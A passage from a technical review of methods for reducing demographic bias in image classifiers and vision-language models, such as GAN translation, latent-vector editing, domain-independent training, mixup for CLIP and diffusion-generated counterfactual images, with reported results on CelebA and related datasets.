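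The method still requires someone to check that the reference set is balanced. In these tests, both sets came from CelebA, so they differed systematically only in the chosen attributes. A reference set from another source would probably also differ in lighting or backgrounds, and the weights would reflect those differences too. Weighting images of men five times as heavily doesn't add new ones, so the GAN still learns the smaller group from few examples. Choi and colleagues warn that other image features may vary less as a result.

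### Translating each photograph into other groups

*Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues, 2020) uses a GAN to generate a version of each real photograph for every other group. Each new image keeps the original's target label. The original and each generated version form a counterfactual pair if only the group differs.

In the example dataset, the GAN would generate 320 female doctors from the 320 male doctors, and 80 male doctors from the 80 female doctors. Translating the other 600 people as well would bring the totals to 400 doctors and 600 non-doctors of each gender. Gender and occupation would then be statistically independent, whatever the original imbalance.

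The translations came from StarGAN. According to *StarGAN* (2017), one generator and one discriminator can handle many groups, and can learn from several datasets with different labels. Its generator minimizes:

L = L_adv + λ₁L_cls + λ₂L_cyc

L_adv rewards realistic images, and L_cls rewards images that a classifier assigns to the requested group. L_cyc translates the image back to its original group and measures the difference from the original photograph:

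L_cyc = E‖G(G(x, s̄), s) − x‖₁

Here, s is the original group and s̄ is the new one. This term discourages changes to the person's pose or expression, since the generator would have to undo them. Training requires group labels but no target labels.

Sharmanska and colleagues tested the method on classifying smiles in CelebA, with four groups defined by gender and age. They also tested it on classifying faces into seven age ranges in Diversity in Faces, with lighter and darker skin as the groups. They trained simple classifiers on features from a face-recognition network. The table gives average differences between groups in percentage points.

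| Training data | CelebA accuracy | CelebA TPR difference | CelebA FPR difference | Diversity in Faces TPR difference | Diversity in Faces FPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 89.7% | 6.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Real and translated images | 88.9% | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Real images and matched real ones | 88.8% | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Reweighted real images | 89.3% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

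The matched images were similar photographs from another group with the same target label. Translation clearly beat training on the original images, but reweighting did about as well without generating any images. As with selective mixup, much of the benefit may have come from changing the proportions of the groups. On the Adult records, translation narrowed both the FPR and TPR differences, while reweighting nearly eliminated the FPR difference but widened the TPR difference from 8.0 to 14.3 points.

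### One generator for many attributes

Li and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *CAT*, trained a single GAN on CelebA's 162,770 training images and chose the attributes afterward. Their generator was StyleGAN2, which takes a separate latent vector for each level of detail, from face shape to skin color. The method works as follows:

1. Generate a small set of images and have people mark which ones show the attribute, such as blond hair.
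2. Find the entries of the latent vectors that are similar in every pair of images with the attribute.
3. Add the entries that differ in every pair made up of one image with the attribute and one without it.
4. Draw a new random latent vector and replace the selected entries with values from an image that has the attribute.
5. Generate the image and label it as having the attribute.

Two latent entries count as similar if they differ by less than 2√2, and as different if they differ by more than √2. Because the entries follow a standard normal distribution, about 95% of the entries in two random vectors would count as similar, so the selection only becomes meaningful after comparing many pairs.

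Li and Abd-Almageed used the images to balance CelebA by both gender and facial attribute. Balancing gender alone isn't enough. Even with equal numbers of men and women, 42% of the men had the label "big nose" and only 10% of the women did. For nine such attributes, they compared image classifiers trained on gender-balanced data, on resampled real data and on data that included CAT's images:

| Training data | Average precision | DEO (points) |
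|---|---|---|
| Gender-balanced | 74.7% | 23.4 |
| Resampled | 68.8% | 9.4 |
| CAT | 72.6% | 8.4 |

CAT's main advantage over resampling was higher precision, since the gaps were similar. The paper's appendix calculates DEO from average precision instead of false negative rates, so these figures may not be comparable with DEO elsewhere. CAT did better on fairness than an earlier method that edits whole latent vectors.

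### The cost of one GAN per bias

Li and Abd-Almageed argue that the earlier methods require a new GAN for each bias, although they don't report how much time or compute this takes. The need for a new GAN is clearest with Fairness GAN, which learns the target label, the protected attribute and the fairness criterion together. Sattigeri and colleagues trained eight GANs for four tasks, two for each. Covering 50 occupations and three protected attributes under one criterion would take 150 GANs.

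| Method | Information needed | When a new GAN is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness GAN | Group and target labels | New target label, protected attribute or criterion |
| FairGAN | Group and target labels | New target label or protected attribute |
| Reference set | A set with the desired balance | New desired balance |
| StarGAN translation | Group labels | New protected attribute |
| CAT | A few labeled generated images per attribute | Only for attributes the GAN can't depict |

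The argument is overstated for StarGAN. StarGAN is trained without the target label, so the same translated faces could be used to train classifiers for smiling, glasses or any other label that the translation preserves.

A shared generator saves computing time, but each new attribute still needs human labels and checks. The generator's faults also affect every dataset made with it. For example, if it rarely produces images of older Black women, those datasets will contain few of them.

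### How a GAN can worsen the imbalance

An ordinary GAN reproduces the skew of its training set and may also leave out rare kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse. Suppose a generator reproduced the 1,000 example photographs perfectly, except that it never produced a female doctor, the subject of 8% of them. Even the best possible discriminator would then classify images as real or generated with only 54% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Learning to produce the missing images would therefore improve the generator's training objective only slightly.

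Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, tested whether GANs preserve the share of underrepresented groups, using 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities. Annotators judged 50 real faces and 150 from each of two GANs. They saw mostly feminine features in 20% of the real faces but only 7% of those from DCGAN, a simple and popular model. The share judged to have non-white skin fell from 24% to 1%. ProGAN, a more advanced model, showed no clear loss of feminine faces, but only 11% of its faces were judged to have non-white skin.

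To label the faces less subjectively, Jain and colleagues also ran Microsoft's face classifier on 5,000 images from each source. It labeled 16.5% of the real faces female, compared with 14.8% from ProGAN, 11.8% from DCGAN and 3.9% from AdaGAN, a model designed to reduce mode collapse. The drop was much smaller with ProGAN, the better generator, but it didn't disappear.

If a GAN trained on the 400 example doctors reduced the share of women by the same proportion as annotators found for DCGAN, 400 new images would include about 27 women. Adding them to the dataset would double the number of doctors but raise skew from 0.80 to 0.87.

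Translation can fail in a similar way. Jain and colleagues trained CycleGAN, another image-to-image model, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. In the examples they show, it lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine. They didn't count how often this happened.

GANs don't always amplify racial imbalance in their training data. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar et al., 2022) varied the racial makeup of the training data and found that the generated images preserved it. However, truncation, which improves image quality by keeping latent vectors close to the average, made the imbalance worse. A developer who uses truncation to get cleaner faces may therefore get fewer images of the groups the GAN was meant to supply.

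### Checks before using the images

To measure group shares, researchers can count every combination of group and label in a large random sample generated with the same truncation setting as the final dataset. A classifier can do most of the counting, but if it mislabels 2% of men as women, a GAN that generates only men will appear to produce 2% women. Tracking the faces that the classifier can't classify also helps. For AdaGAN, these made up 3% of the real images and 12% of the generated ones.

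**Image quality by group.** Developers usually measure image quality with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images; lower scores are better. An overall FID can hide poor images of a small group, so developers should calculate it for each group, using equal sample sizes. Choi and colleagues warn that FID can also give better scores to models with little bias correction, so they measured it against a balanced set.

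Human ratings can supplement FID. Jain and colleagues found that annotators agreed less about DCGAN's female and non-White faces than about its male and White ones, which suggests that the female and non-White faces were of lower quality. But ratings can also reflect the raters' own biases. Maluleke and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred generated images of White people to those of Black people. Asking the same raters to judge real photographs of each group would help separate preference from image quality.

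A GAN trained on photographs of only 80 female doctors may reproduce some of them almost exactly. These near-copies add no variety and could expose a real person's face. Comparing each generated image with its closest training image, using features from a face-recognition model, can reveal them. The same comparison for real photographs that weren't in the training set provides a baseline. Generated faces are suspect if they are much closer to a training image than those photographs are. Translated images resemble their originals by design, so the check for them is whether the group changed and everything else stayed the same.

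Human reviewers should record the group and target label they see in each image without knowing the intended ones. All of these methods need this check, because translating an image can remove a smile and editing a latent vector can fail to produce blond hair. If reviewers find no errors in 100 images, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, so they should check every image in small groups. The example dataset needs 360 images, which is few enough for people to check them all.

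## Editing a GAN's latent vectors to break a correlation

A developer can also leave the GAN biased and correct for the bias when choosing its latent vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues developed this method for face-attribute classifiers, and several later papers use it as the standard GAN baseline. All the results below come from image classifiers, not VLMs.

Suppose most of the people wearing hats in a set of photographs are men. Most of the hat wearers generated by a GAN trained on these photographs will be men too, but the right latent vector may still produce a woman in a hat. To find such a vector, the method starts from the latent vector for, say, a man in a hat and calculates the smallest change that makes the person a woman and keeps the hat.

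### The procedure

1. Train an ordinary GAN on the biased photographs. This step needs no labels.
2. Train baseline classifiers on the same photographs, one for the target label (hat) and one for the protected attribute (gender).
3. Generate 10,000 images and label them with these classifiers.
4. In the space of latent vectors, fit one linear boundary between hats and no hats, and another between men and women.
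5. Draw new latent vectors. For each one, calculate a partner with the same target score and the opposite group score.
6. Generate the images for 160,000 such pairs, with the same target label for both images in a pair.
7. Add the pairs to the real photographs and train the final classifier on everything.

Any labeled attribute can take the place of gender. On their project page, Ramaswamy and colleagues illustrate the method with hats correlated with glasses, where the edits add or remove the glasses.

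The same GAN can be reused for a new target label, but each label needs its own boundary, partners and classifier. In *Through a fair looking-glass*, Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2022) reimplemented the method with a single GAN whose latent vectors have 512 entries. They used it to separate gender from 26 CelebA labels, one at a time.

Nobody checks the generated images by hand in this procedure. Any systematic mistakes a baseline classifier makes affect the boundaries and then the labels in the final training set.

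### Calculating the partner

A linear boundary consists of a direction w and an intercept b. The score of a latent vector z is w·z + b, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. If w has length 1, the score is the signed distance from the boundary. We write s_t for the target score and s_g for the group score.

The partner is z′ = z + δ, and the change δ has to satisfy two equations:

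w_t·δ = 0

w_g·δ = −2s_g

The first equation keeps the target score unchanged, and the second changes the group score from s_g to −s_g. Two equations with 512 unknowns have infinitely many solutions. The method uses the shortest, on the assumption that a small change will leave the pose, background and other features mostly intact.

Any part of δ at right angles to both w_t and w_g would add length without helping to satisfy either equation, so the shortest δ is a combination of those two directions. It must also be at right angles to w_t. Apart from its scale, only one combination qualifies:

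u = w_g − ρw_t, where ρ = w_g·w_t

This is the group direction with its overlap with the target direction removed. Because w_g·u = 1 − ρ², the second equation fixes the scale, and the partner is:

z′ = z − [2(w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − ρ²)] (w_g − ρw_t)

Applying the formula to z′ gives z again. Every target score therefore occurs equally often on both sides of the group boundary, so group and target are independent within the pairs, provided the boundaries are accurate. The formula has no solution if ρ is 1 or −1, because the two boundaries are then parallel and any change to the group score also changes the target score.

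### A two-dimensional example

In a simple example, latent vectors have two entries, the group classifier has weights w_g = (1, 0), the target classifier has weights w_t = (0.6, 0.8), and neither has an intercept. A positive group score means "man", and a positive target score means "hat". The vector z = (1, 0.5) has a group score of 1 and a target score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the GAN generates an image of a man in a hat.

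Here ρ = 0.6 and 1 − ρ² = 0.64. The direction of the edit is:

u = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The partner is:

z′ = (1, 0.5) − (2 / 0.64) × (0.64, −0.48) = (1, 0.5) − (2, −1.5) = (−1, 2)

Its group score is −1 and its target score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1, so it should produce a woman in a hat.

Simply reflecting z across the group boundary would give (−1, 0.5), which has a target score of −0.2, so the hat would probably disappear. This happens because the GAN learned to associate hats with men, so moving away from men also moves away from hats. The correct edit compensates by raising the second entry from 0.5 to 2.

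The compensation preserves the target attribute only if the fitted target boundary is accurate. Suppose hats depend on the second entry alone, but the fitted boundary gives men higher hat scores because the baseline classifier treated male faces as evidence of a hat. The vector (1, −1) produces a man without a hat, and its fitted score of −0.2 correctly indicates no hat. Its partner, (−1, 0.5), produces a woman in a hat because its second entry is positive, but the training set labels the image "no hat" because the fitted score is still −0.2.

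### Strong correlations need large edits

The length of the edit is 2|s_g| / √(1 − ρ²). In the example, the length is 2.5, but it would be 2 if the two directions were unrelated. As ρ approaches 1, the length grows without limit.

If we assume for simplicity that the entries of a latent vector are independent and normally distributed, and that each boundary divides the images in half, then ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The skew of the generated images is then ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

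| Skew of generated images | ρ | Length of edit, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 6.4 |

At a skew of 0.95, an image with a group score of 1 has to move almost 13 units along a direction in which nearly all the GAN's training vectors lie within 3 units of zero. The GAN was never trained to produce realistic images from such vectors. The table is only a rough guide, because most CelebA labels don't split the images in half, but it gives one reason to expect the method to work worst where the imbalance is greatest.

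### Results on CelebA

Ramaswamy and colleagues left out CelebA labels with very few positive examples and sorted the other 26 into three categories. They called labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses" gender-independent. Others, such as "young", were gender-dependent because the labeling seemed to follow different standards for men and women. They classed labels such as "big lips" as inconsistent because they often couldn't tell the positive examples from the negative ones.

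For the gender-independent labels, average precision fell from 83.9% to 83.0% and DEO fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points. The confidence intervals overlapped for both measures, so this experiment alone doesn't firmly establish either change. Bias amplification also improved, as did a measure of the difference between men's and women's score distributions.

Two other groups reimplemented the method on mostly the same labels. Both found a modest drop in DEO and a small loss of accuracy, which makes the effect more likely to be real.

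| Implementation | Performance before | Performance after | DEO before | DEO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 83.9% average precision | 83.0% | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| Rajabi and colleagues | 84.3% average precision | 83.1% | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| Zietlow and colleagues | 92.5% accuracy | 92.1% | 12.5 | 9.1 |

The gain is modest partly because the real photographs stay in the training set with their original imbalance. Suppose a label has a skew of 0.8 in CelebA's 162,770 training images, the 320,000 generated images are perfectly balanced, and the label is equally common in both sets. The combined skew is then 0.60. With 160,000 generated images, the number Rajabi and colleagues used, it is 0.65.

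Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried adding unedited GAN images, which made fairness worse than using no generated images at all. This is expected, because the unedited images repeat the original correlation and the baseline classifiers that label them have learned it too. The result also means the benefit must come from the pairing and not just from having more images.

The average gap doesn't show which group's results changed, but Zietlow and colleagues also report true positive rates separately for the better-served and worse-served gender, averaged over 13 labels. In their implementation, the rate fell from 73.9% to 70.4% for the better-served group and from 61.3% to 61.2% for the worse-served group. The entire reduction in DEO came from missing more positive examples in the better-served group, which wouldn't help a developer who wants a classifier to find more of the women wearing hats.

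### When the target is easy to learn

Gains were small when the target label was easier to learn than the protected attribute. A classifier uses gender only if gender helps reduce its errors. Eyeglasses, for instance, are visible in almost any photograph of someone wearing them, so the rest of the face adds little to a classifier's prediction. Breaking the correlation in the training data then has little effect, because the classifier was hardly using gender.

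This suggests a quick check of the baseline classifier's DEO before training a GAN. If the DEO for a label is already small despite high skew, the classifier's predictions probably don't depend on the correlation, and balanced pairs are unlikely to help much.

### Domain-independent training at high skew

Latent editing falls short most clearly on highly skewed labels, where Ramaswamy and colleagues report a DEO of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for domain-independent training, which generates no images.

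Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, introduced domain-independent training. "Domain" here means the protected group. The classifier has one shared network that turns photographs into features, followed by a separate output layer for each group:

1. During training, use a photograph of a man to update the shared network and the men's output layer, and a photograph of a woman to update the shared network and the women's output layer.
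2. At test time, run every photograph through both output layers.
3. Add the two scores for each label and predict from the total.

The men's output layer is trained only on men, so it can't use gender to predict hats. It still learns that hats are common among men, and the women's layer learns that they are rare among women. Adding the two layers' scores applies both base rates to every photograph, so a man no longer starts with a higher hat score than a woman. The method needs group labels only during training.

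Wang and colleagues first tested the domain-independent classifier on CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which color takes the place of gender. Five of the ten classes are 95% color images, and the other five are 95% grayscale. On a test set with equal numbers of color and grayscale images, an ordinary classifier was 88.5% accurate and the domain-independent classifier was 92.0% accurate. Using only the output layer for the image's type, color or grayscale, gave 88.9%, so most of the gain depended on combining both layers.

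The same experiment shows how much damage a correlation can do. Oddly, a classifier trained entirely on grayscale images scored 93.0% on color images, while the ordinary classifier scored 89.0%.

On CelebA, Wang and colleagues weighted the test images so that men and women counted equally among the positive examples of each label. Mean average precision was 74.7% for the baseline and 76.3% for domain-independent training. The improvement correlated with skew at 0.71, and every label with a skew above 0.8 improved. At lower skew, the harm from training each output layer on only part of the data could outweigh the benefit. Latent editing shows the reverse pattern, so the two methods suit different labels.

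But simple oversampling, which repeats the rare combinations during training, did even better on CelebA, at 77.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dataset and the similarity of the two groups' images. When they replaced the grayscale images in CIFAR-10S with pictures from ImageNet, oversampling fell slightly below the baseline because the classifier memorized the few repeated images. Latent editing might be more useful there because it produces new images, but the GAN would also have few examples to learn from.

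### Reweighting, adversarial training and other GANs

Zietlow and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same 13 gender-independent labels. The first four rows of the table come from classifiers that predict all the labels at once, and the last two from a separate classifier for each label, so each method's baseline is the nearest one above it. All figures are percentages except DEO, which is in points.

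| Method | Accuracy | TPR, better-served group | TPR, worse-served group | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all labels together | 91.8 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 |
| Reweighting | 91.5 | 67.4 | 59.7 | 7.7 |
| Adversarial training | 90.9 | 59.6 | 40.7 | 18.9 |
| Domain-independent training | 91.2 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 9.6 |
| Baseline, one label at a time | 92.5 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Latent editing | 92.1 | 70.4 | 61.2 | 9.1 |

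Reweighting halved DEO and raised the true positive rate for the worse-served group, while losing about as much accuracy as latent editing. It needs no GAN, boundaries or generated images. Domain-independent training raised the true positive rate for both groups, but its accuracy fell, so it must also have produced more false positives. Part of its gain therefore came from making more positive predictions overall.

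Adversarial training, which tries to hide the protected attribute, worsened the results on every measure in the table. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it also lowered mean average precision on CelebA, from 74.7% to 71.9%. They argue that other features can stand in for the protected attribute, so removing every trace of it also removes information the classifier needs. In tests by Rajabi and colleagues, a version of adversarial training had a lower DEO than latent editing, but its average precision on gender-independent labels was only 21.8%, and a classifier that performs so badly can easily have a small gap.

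Fairness GAN narrowed the gender gap for "attractive" but greatly reduced accuracy. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) tested latent editing on the same label, also with gender as the protected attribute. Latent editing reduced the equalized odds gap, which averages gender differences over both values of the label, from 27.8 to 24.1 points and left accuracy unchanged at 79.6%. The experiments used different classifiers and measures, so their results can only be compared broadly. Latent editing probably avoids a similar loss of accuracy because it keeps the real photographs in the training set.

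The same paper's method did far better than either. It trains the classifier to give images with the same target label similar features, and contrasts each image only with images of the same gender that have the other label, so gender doesn't help to tell them apart. This reduced the gap to 6.5 points with 79.1% accuracy, and adding the edited GAN images reduced it to 4.2 points with 79.6% accuracy. Latent editing may therefore be more useful alongside a change in training than in place of one.

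Latent editing holds the target score fixed, though only as measured by a fitted boundary. StarGAN translation, the other main GAN method, has no loss term specifically for preserving the target label.

### Labels that depend on perceived gender

Latent editing assumes that a label means the same thing for both groups. Suppose annotators call men young up to the age of 45 but women only up to 35. If an edit changes only the gender of a 40-year-old man labeled "young", it produces a 40-year-old woman with the same label, though the annotators would have called her "not young". The classifier then learns one standard from the generated pairs and another from the real photographs. If it applies the first standard to a 40-year-old woman in the test set and calls her "young", its answer is marked wrong because the test labels follow the annotators' standard.

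Rajabi and colleagues found almost no benefit on such labels. DEO fell from 24.3 to 24.0 points, while average precision fell from 79.0% to 76.3%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tried fitting a separate target boundary for each gender, so that the latent direction for "young" could differ between men and women. On gender-dependent labels, this lowered DEO to 17.2 points, from 21.4 with a shared boundary. This is an improvement by the dataset's labels, but it preserves the double standard in them, since a woman has to look younger than a man to count as "young". In the invented example, the 40-year-old man's partner would therefore become a younger woman.

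Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, provide evidence that the "attractive" label works this way. They grouped CelebA's other labels by which ones tend to occur together and assigned each of the 202,599 images to the group it matched best. In a group associated with youth, makeup and smiling, annotators had labeled about 75% of the women and 28% of the men attractive. In a group associated with aging, facial hair and larger bodies, they had labeled about 6% of the women and 10% of the men attractive. Few women fell into the second group, and they may have differed from the men in it in other aspects of appearance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gender.

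Park and He also trained separate models to predict "attractive" for each gender from the other labels. The label "chubby" lowered the predicted score for women but had roughly no effect, or a slightly positive one, for men. Smiling generally raised the score for women and lowered it for men. A single linear boundary can't represent associations that point in opposite directions for the two groups. Equalizing how often men and women are labeled "attractive" would leave these different standards in place, so Park and He recommend examining the label before balancing it.

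Even attributes that Ramaswamy and colleagues classed as gender-independent can be labeled inconsistently. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images. The two labelers disagreed on 169 images for "young" and 377 for "attractive", but on 512 for "high cheekbones", one of the gender-independent attributes, where their agreement was no better than guessing.

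CelebA's original labels for high cheekbones are more consistent than this suggests. Only 343 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces had contradictory values. The original annotators may have been recording something more visible, possibly smiles, since Park and He report a correlation of 0.68 between "high cheekbones" and "smiling". A classifier can learn such a label well, but a gender gap in detecting it would be hard to interpret.

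Some of the apparently objective labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues estimated that about 21% of the images labeled as not having a slightly open mouth do have one, while under 2% of the images labeled as having one are mislabeled. For gray hair, about 17% of the positive labels were wrong. These errors affect latent editing twice, first through the baseline classifiers that label the 10,000 generated images and again when the final classifier is scored. If the errors are more common for one gender, they could create or hide a gap of a few points, about the size of the method's reported improvements.

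### Starting from real photographs

The basic method starts from random latent vectors, so both people in each pair are artificial. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried generating partners for real people. They used GAN inversion to find a latent vector that approximately reproduces a given photograph, then edited that vector to generate the partner, but this didn't help. Inversion is imperfect, so the partner can differ from the photograph in ways unrelated to the edit.

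Zietlow and colleagues used inversion to generate new images without trying to change anyone's gender. Their method, g-SMOTE, converts a photograph to its latent vector, finds similar photographs with the same target label, and generates an image from a random point between their latent vectors. After each training step, an adaptive version checks which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out data and adds images from that group.

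With men and women as the two groups, adaptive g-SMOTE raised accuracy for the worse-served gender from 90.1% to 90.4%, although DEO rose from 12.5 to 14.3 points. Latent editing did not improve that accuracy, but the gain from adaptive g-SMOTE was small, and each figure came from the best point during training.

The effects were much larger when the researchers treated each combination of gender and target label as a group. Averaged over 32 labels, with 160,000 training images, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and DEO fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Without the adaptive step, adding the same kind of generated images left worst-group accuracy at 61.8% and DEO at 21.9 points. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from choosing which group to add images for. The comparison didn't include adaptive sampling of real photographs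 alone, so it's unclear whether the images needed to come from a GAN.

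## Extending augmentation to image-caption pairs

A developer can average a face classifier's labels, such as 0 and 1, or copy them onto a new image, but CLIP learns from images paired with sentences. A blended image has no natural caption because no sentence lies 70% of the way from "A man reads an X-ray" to "A woman rides a horse". Captions can also mention gender, so if an edit turns the man in a photograph into a woman, the word "he" in its caption becomes wrong. Training on that pair would teach the model to match images of women with "he".

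### Keeping the image and caption consistent

Take a photograph of a male doctor with the caption "A doctor shows his patient an X-ray." A developer who wants to weaken the link between doctors and men can augment this pair in three ways:

| Approach | Image | Text | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix vectors | The photograph's vector, blended with that of a female doctor | The two captions' vectors, blended in the same proportions | Nobody can look at the result to check it |
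| Rewrite the caption | The same scene with a woman as the doctor | "A doctor shows her patient an X-ray." | Every word that depends on the doctor's gender has to change, and no others |
| Make the caption group-neutral | Both versions of the scene | "A doctor shows a patient an X-ray." | The pair no longer teaches the model what gender words mean |

Captions are harder to rewrite when they mention someone else. If the original is "A doctor dances with his wife", a program that swaps every gendered word will produce "A doctor dances with her husband", but the wife is still in the picture. When the rewriting works and both versions are in the same training batch, CLIP has to match "his" with the man and "her" with the woman, because the rest of the caption fits both images equally well. The model still learns to recognize gender, which it needs for a search like "a woman holding an X-ray",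 but these two pairs don't teach it to associate X-rays with men.

A neutral caption acts more directly on the word "doctor". Suppose CLIP gives the neutral caption a similarity of 0.30 with the man's image and 0.28 with the woman's. CLIP's scaling factor τ ends up near 0.01, as Oh, So and colleagues note in *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022), so small differences in similarity matter a great deal. If we ignore the other images in the batch, the caption's probability of matching the man is:

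p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02/0.01)) = 0.88

The caption belongs to both images, so its loss is −ln p − ln(1 − p), or 2.25. The lowest possible loss is 1.39, at p = ½. Training therefore pushes the two doctors toward equal scores, but only if both images are in the same batch. In separate batches, each image is compared with unrelated pictures, and both can easily outscore those pictures while the man's score remains the higher of the two.

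### Blending vectors along a sphere

CLIP scales every image and text vector to length 1, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. Ordinary mixup cuts through the inside of the sphere. Geodesic mixup follows the surface instead:

m(a, b) = a · sin(λθ)/sin θ + b · sin((1 − λ)θ)/sin θ

Here θ is the angle between vectors a and b, and λ comes from a Beta distribution, as in ordinary mixup.

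For a two-dimensional example, let the male doctor's image have the vector (1, 0) and the female doctor's (0.6, 0.8), which are 53° apart. With λ = 0.7, ordinary mixup gives (0.88, 0.24), which has a length of 0.91. Geodesic mixup gives (0.96, 0.27), which has a length of 1 and lies exactly 30% of the way along the arc. Blending the two caption vectors with the same λ gives the matching caption vector, though no sentence corresponds to it. Ordinary mixup followed by rescaling to length 1 comes close to the geodesic result. In an image classification test, Oh and colleagues found that the geodesic version was 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate, depending on τ.

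Their main method, m²-Mix, blends an image's vector with the vector of its own caption, rather than blending two people. It uses the result as a hard negative, a wrong answer that is difficult to tell from the right one. CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions of the sphere, so a photograph of a doctor is fairly far from every caption, including its own. Normally, training compares the photograph with wrong captions such as "A dog runs on a beach." m²-Mix instead compares it with a blend of that caption and the beach picture. Because the blend is part image, it lies closer to the doctor photograph than the beach caption alone did. To keep ranking the true caption above the blend, the model has to move that caption closer to the photograph.

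Three companion methods blend different image-caption pairs. V-Mix blends two images and matches the result with both captions, in proportion to λ. L-Mix blends two captions and matches the result with both images in the same way, and VL-Mix blends both the images and the captions. All three pair examples by their position in the batch, regardless of who is in the picture.

Oh and colleagues tested the full combination mostly by fine-tuning CLIP, which means training the finished model further on new data. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the correct caption ranked first for 71.1% of images before fine-tuning, 81.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.3% with the mixup losses. Ordinary fine-tuning with τ raised to 0.05 did about as well without mixup, at 82.4%. Mixup helped more when the model had only 16 training images per class. On three such classification tasks, it raised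 average accuracy from 62.6% to 66.3%, and to 68.5% with the higher τ. Averaged over ImageNet and four harder or altered versions of it, the best combination of mixup and τ scored 49.8% and ordinary fine-tuning 46.7%, but CLIP scored 50.7% without any fine-tuning.

Other tests covered calibration, captioning and video with missing sound or text. None measured demographic bias, which the method was not designed to reduce. Mixing examples with random partners probably wouldn't reduce it, since this leaves the correlation between group and occupation unchanged.

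A developer could adapt VL-Mix by choosing partners as LISA does, for example by blending examples of male doctors only with examples of female doctors. No one appears to have published a test of cross-group mixup on a VLM. As with classifiers, a test would need a comparison run on the same pairs without blending.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Image generation has advanced much further than mixup for captioned data, because diffusion models take text as input. A GAN must be trained on suitable photographs before it can produce an image of a female doctor, whereas a text-to-image diffusion model needs only a prompt, which can also serve as the caption. Three studies of image classifiers show how the shift from GANs to diffusion models happened.

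D'Incà, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fairness using Vision-Language Driven Image Augmentation*, edited the age and skin color of generated faces. Their diffusion model represents each face as a vector, and they used CLIP to find paths through these vectors between opposite descriptions, such as a young person and an old one, without training or fine-tuning the generator. With age as the protected attribute, adding the edited faces narrowed the fairness gap for three labels, for example from 8.2 to 5.4 points for "chubby", but widened it from 9.2 to 10.6 for "arched eyebrows". For "double chin", the gap fell from 18.7 to 14.2, while reweighting the real photographs cut it to 1.7.

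In *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) still edited a GAN's latent vectors, but without group labels. They fitted two boundaries for "smiling", each influenced by gender to a different degree, and subtracted one from the other to cancel out smiling and leave a direction for gender. They then edited every face by random amounts in that direction and trained the classifier to keep its features the same across the edits. On a biased sample of CelebA, the equalized odds gap fell from 25.3 to 7.4 points, while accuracy stayed at about 88%.

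Fine-tuning the generator on the rare group makes its images look more like those in the dataset. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, did this with Stable Diffusion. They trained a classifier for blond hair on equal numbers of generated images from each group, then retrained only its last layer on real photographs. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.8% to 84.1%. GroupDRO reached 88.9% without generated images. But when 99.9% of the training images fitted the stereotype that blond people are women, GroupDRO fell to 27.2%, while the diffusion method still reached 81.8%. Part of this advantage comes from access to more data, because Stable Diffusion was trained on many web images of blond men, while GroupDRO had hardly any to reweight.

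### SocialCounterfactuals

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on VLMs in *SocialCounterfactuals*. They wrote the captions first, which avoided the problem of rewriting them. Each caption fills a template with a prefix, two attributes and an occupation, as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor". The template produced 54,080 captions from 260 occupations, four prefixes, six races, two genders and five physical characteristics. Captions that share a prefix, an occupation and a pair of attribute types form a set, so each set for race and gender has 12 captions.

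The images in a set should differ only in the attributes being varied, but changing one word of a prompt can make Stable Diffusion generate a different person, pose and background. Howard and colleagues used Prompt-to-Prompt, a technique that reuses the attention maps linking words to regions of the image, to keep details such as a white coat or a wall in place. Reusing the maps for too many of the denoising steps blocks the intended change, while reusing them for too few lets the rest of the scene change too. The best share of steps varies, so the researchers generated each set 100 times with shares drawn at random between 10% and 90%, producing 5.4 million images in total.

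They then filtered the results:

1. Keep a set only if CLIP gives every image a similarity of at least 0.2 with its caption and with the other images in the set.
2. Remove sexual or otherwise unsafe images with a separate classifier. This took out 0.9% to 2.7%.
3. Remove sets in which CLIP can't detect the intended attributes in enough of the images. The researchers labeled a sample of sets by hand to choose the thresholds.

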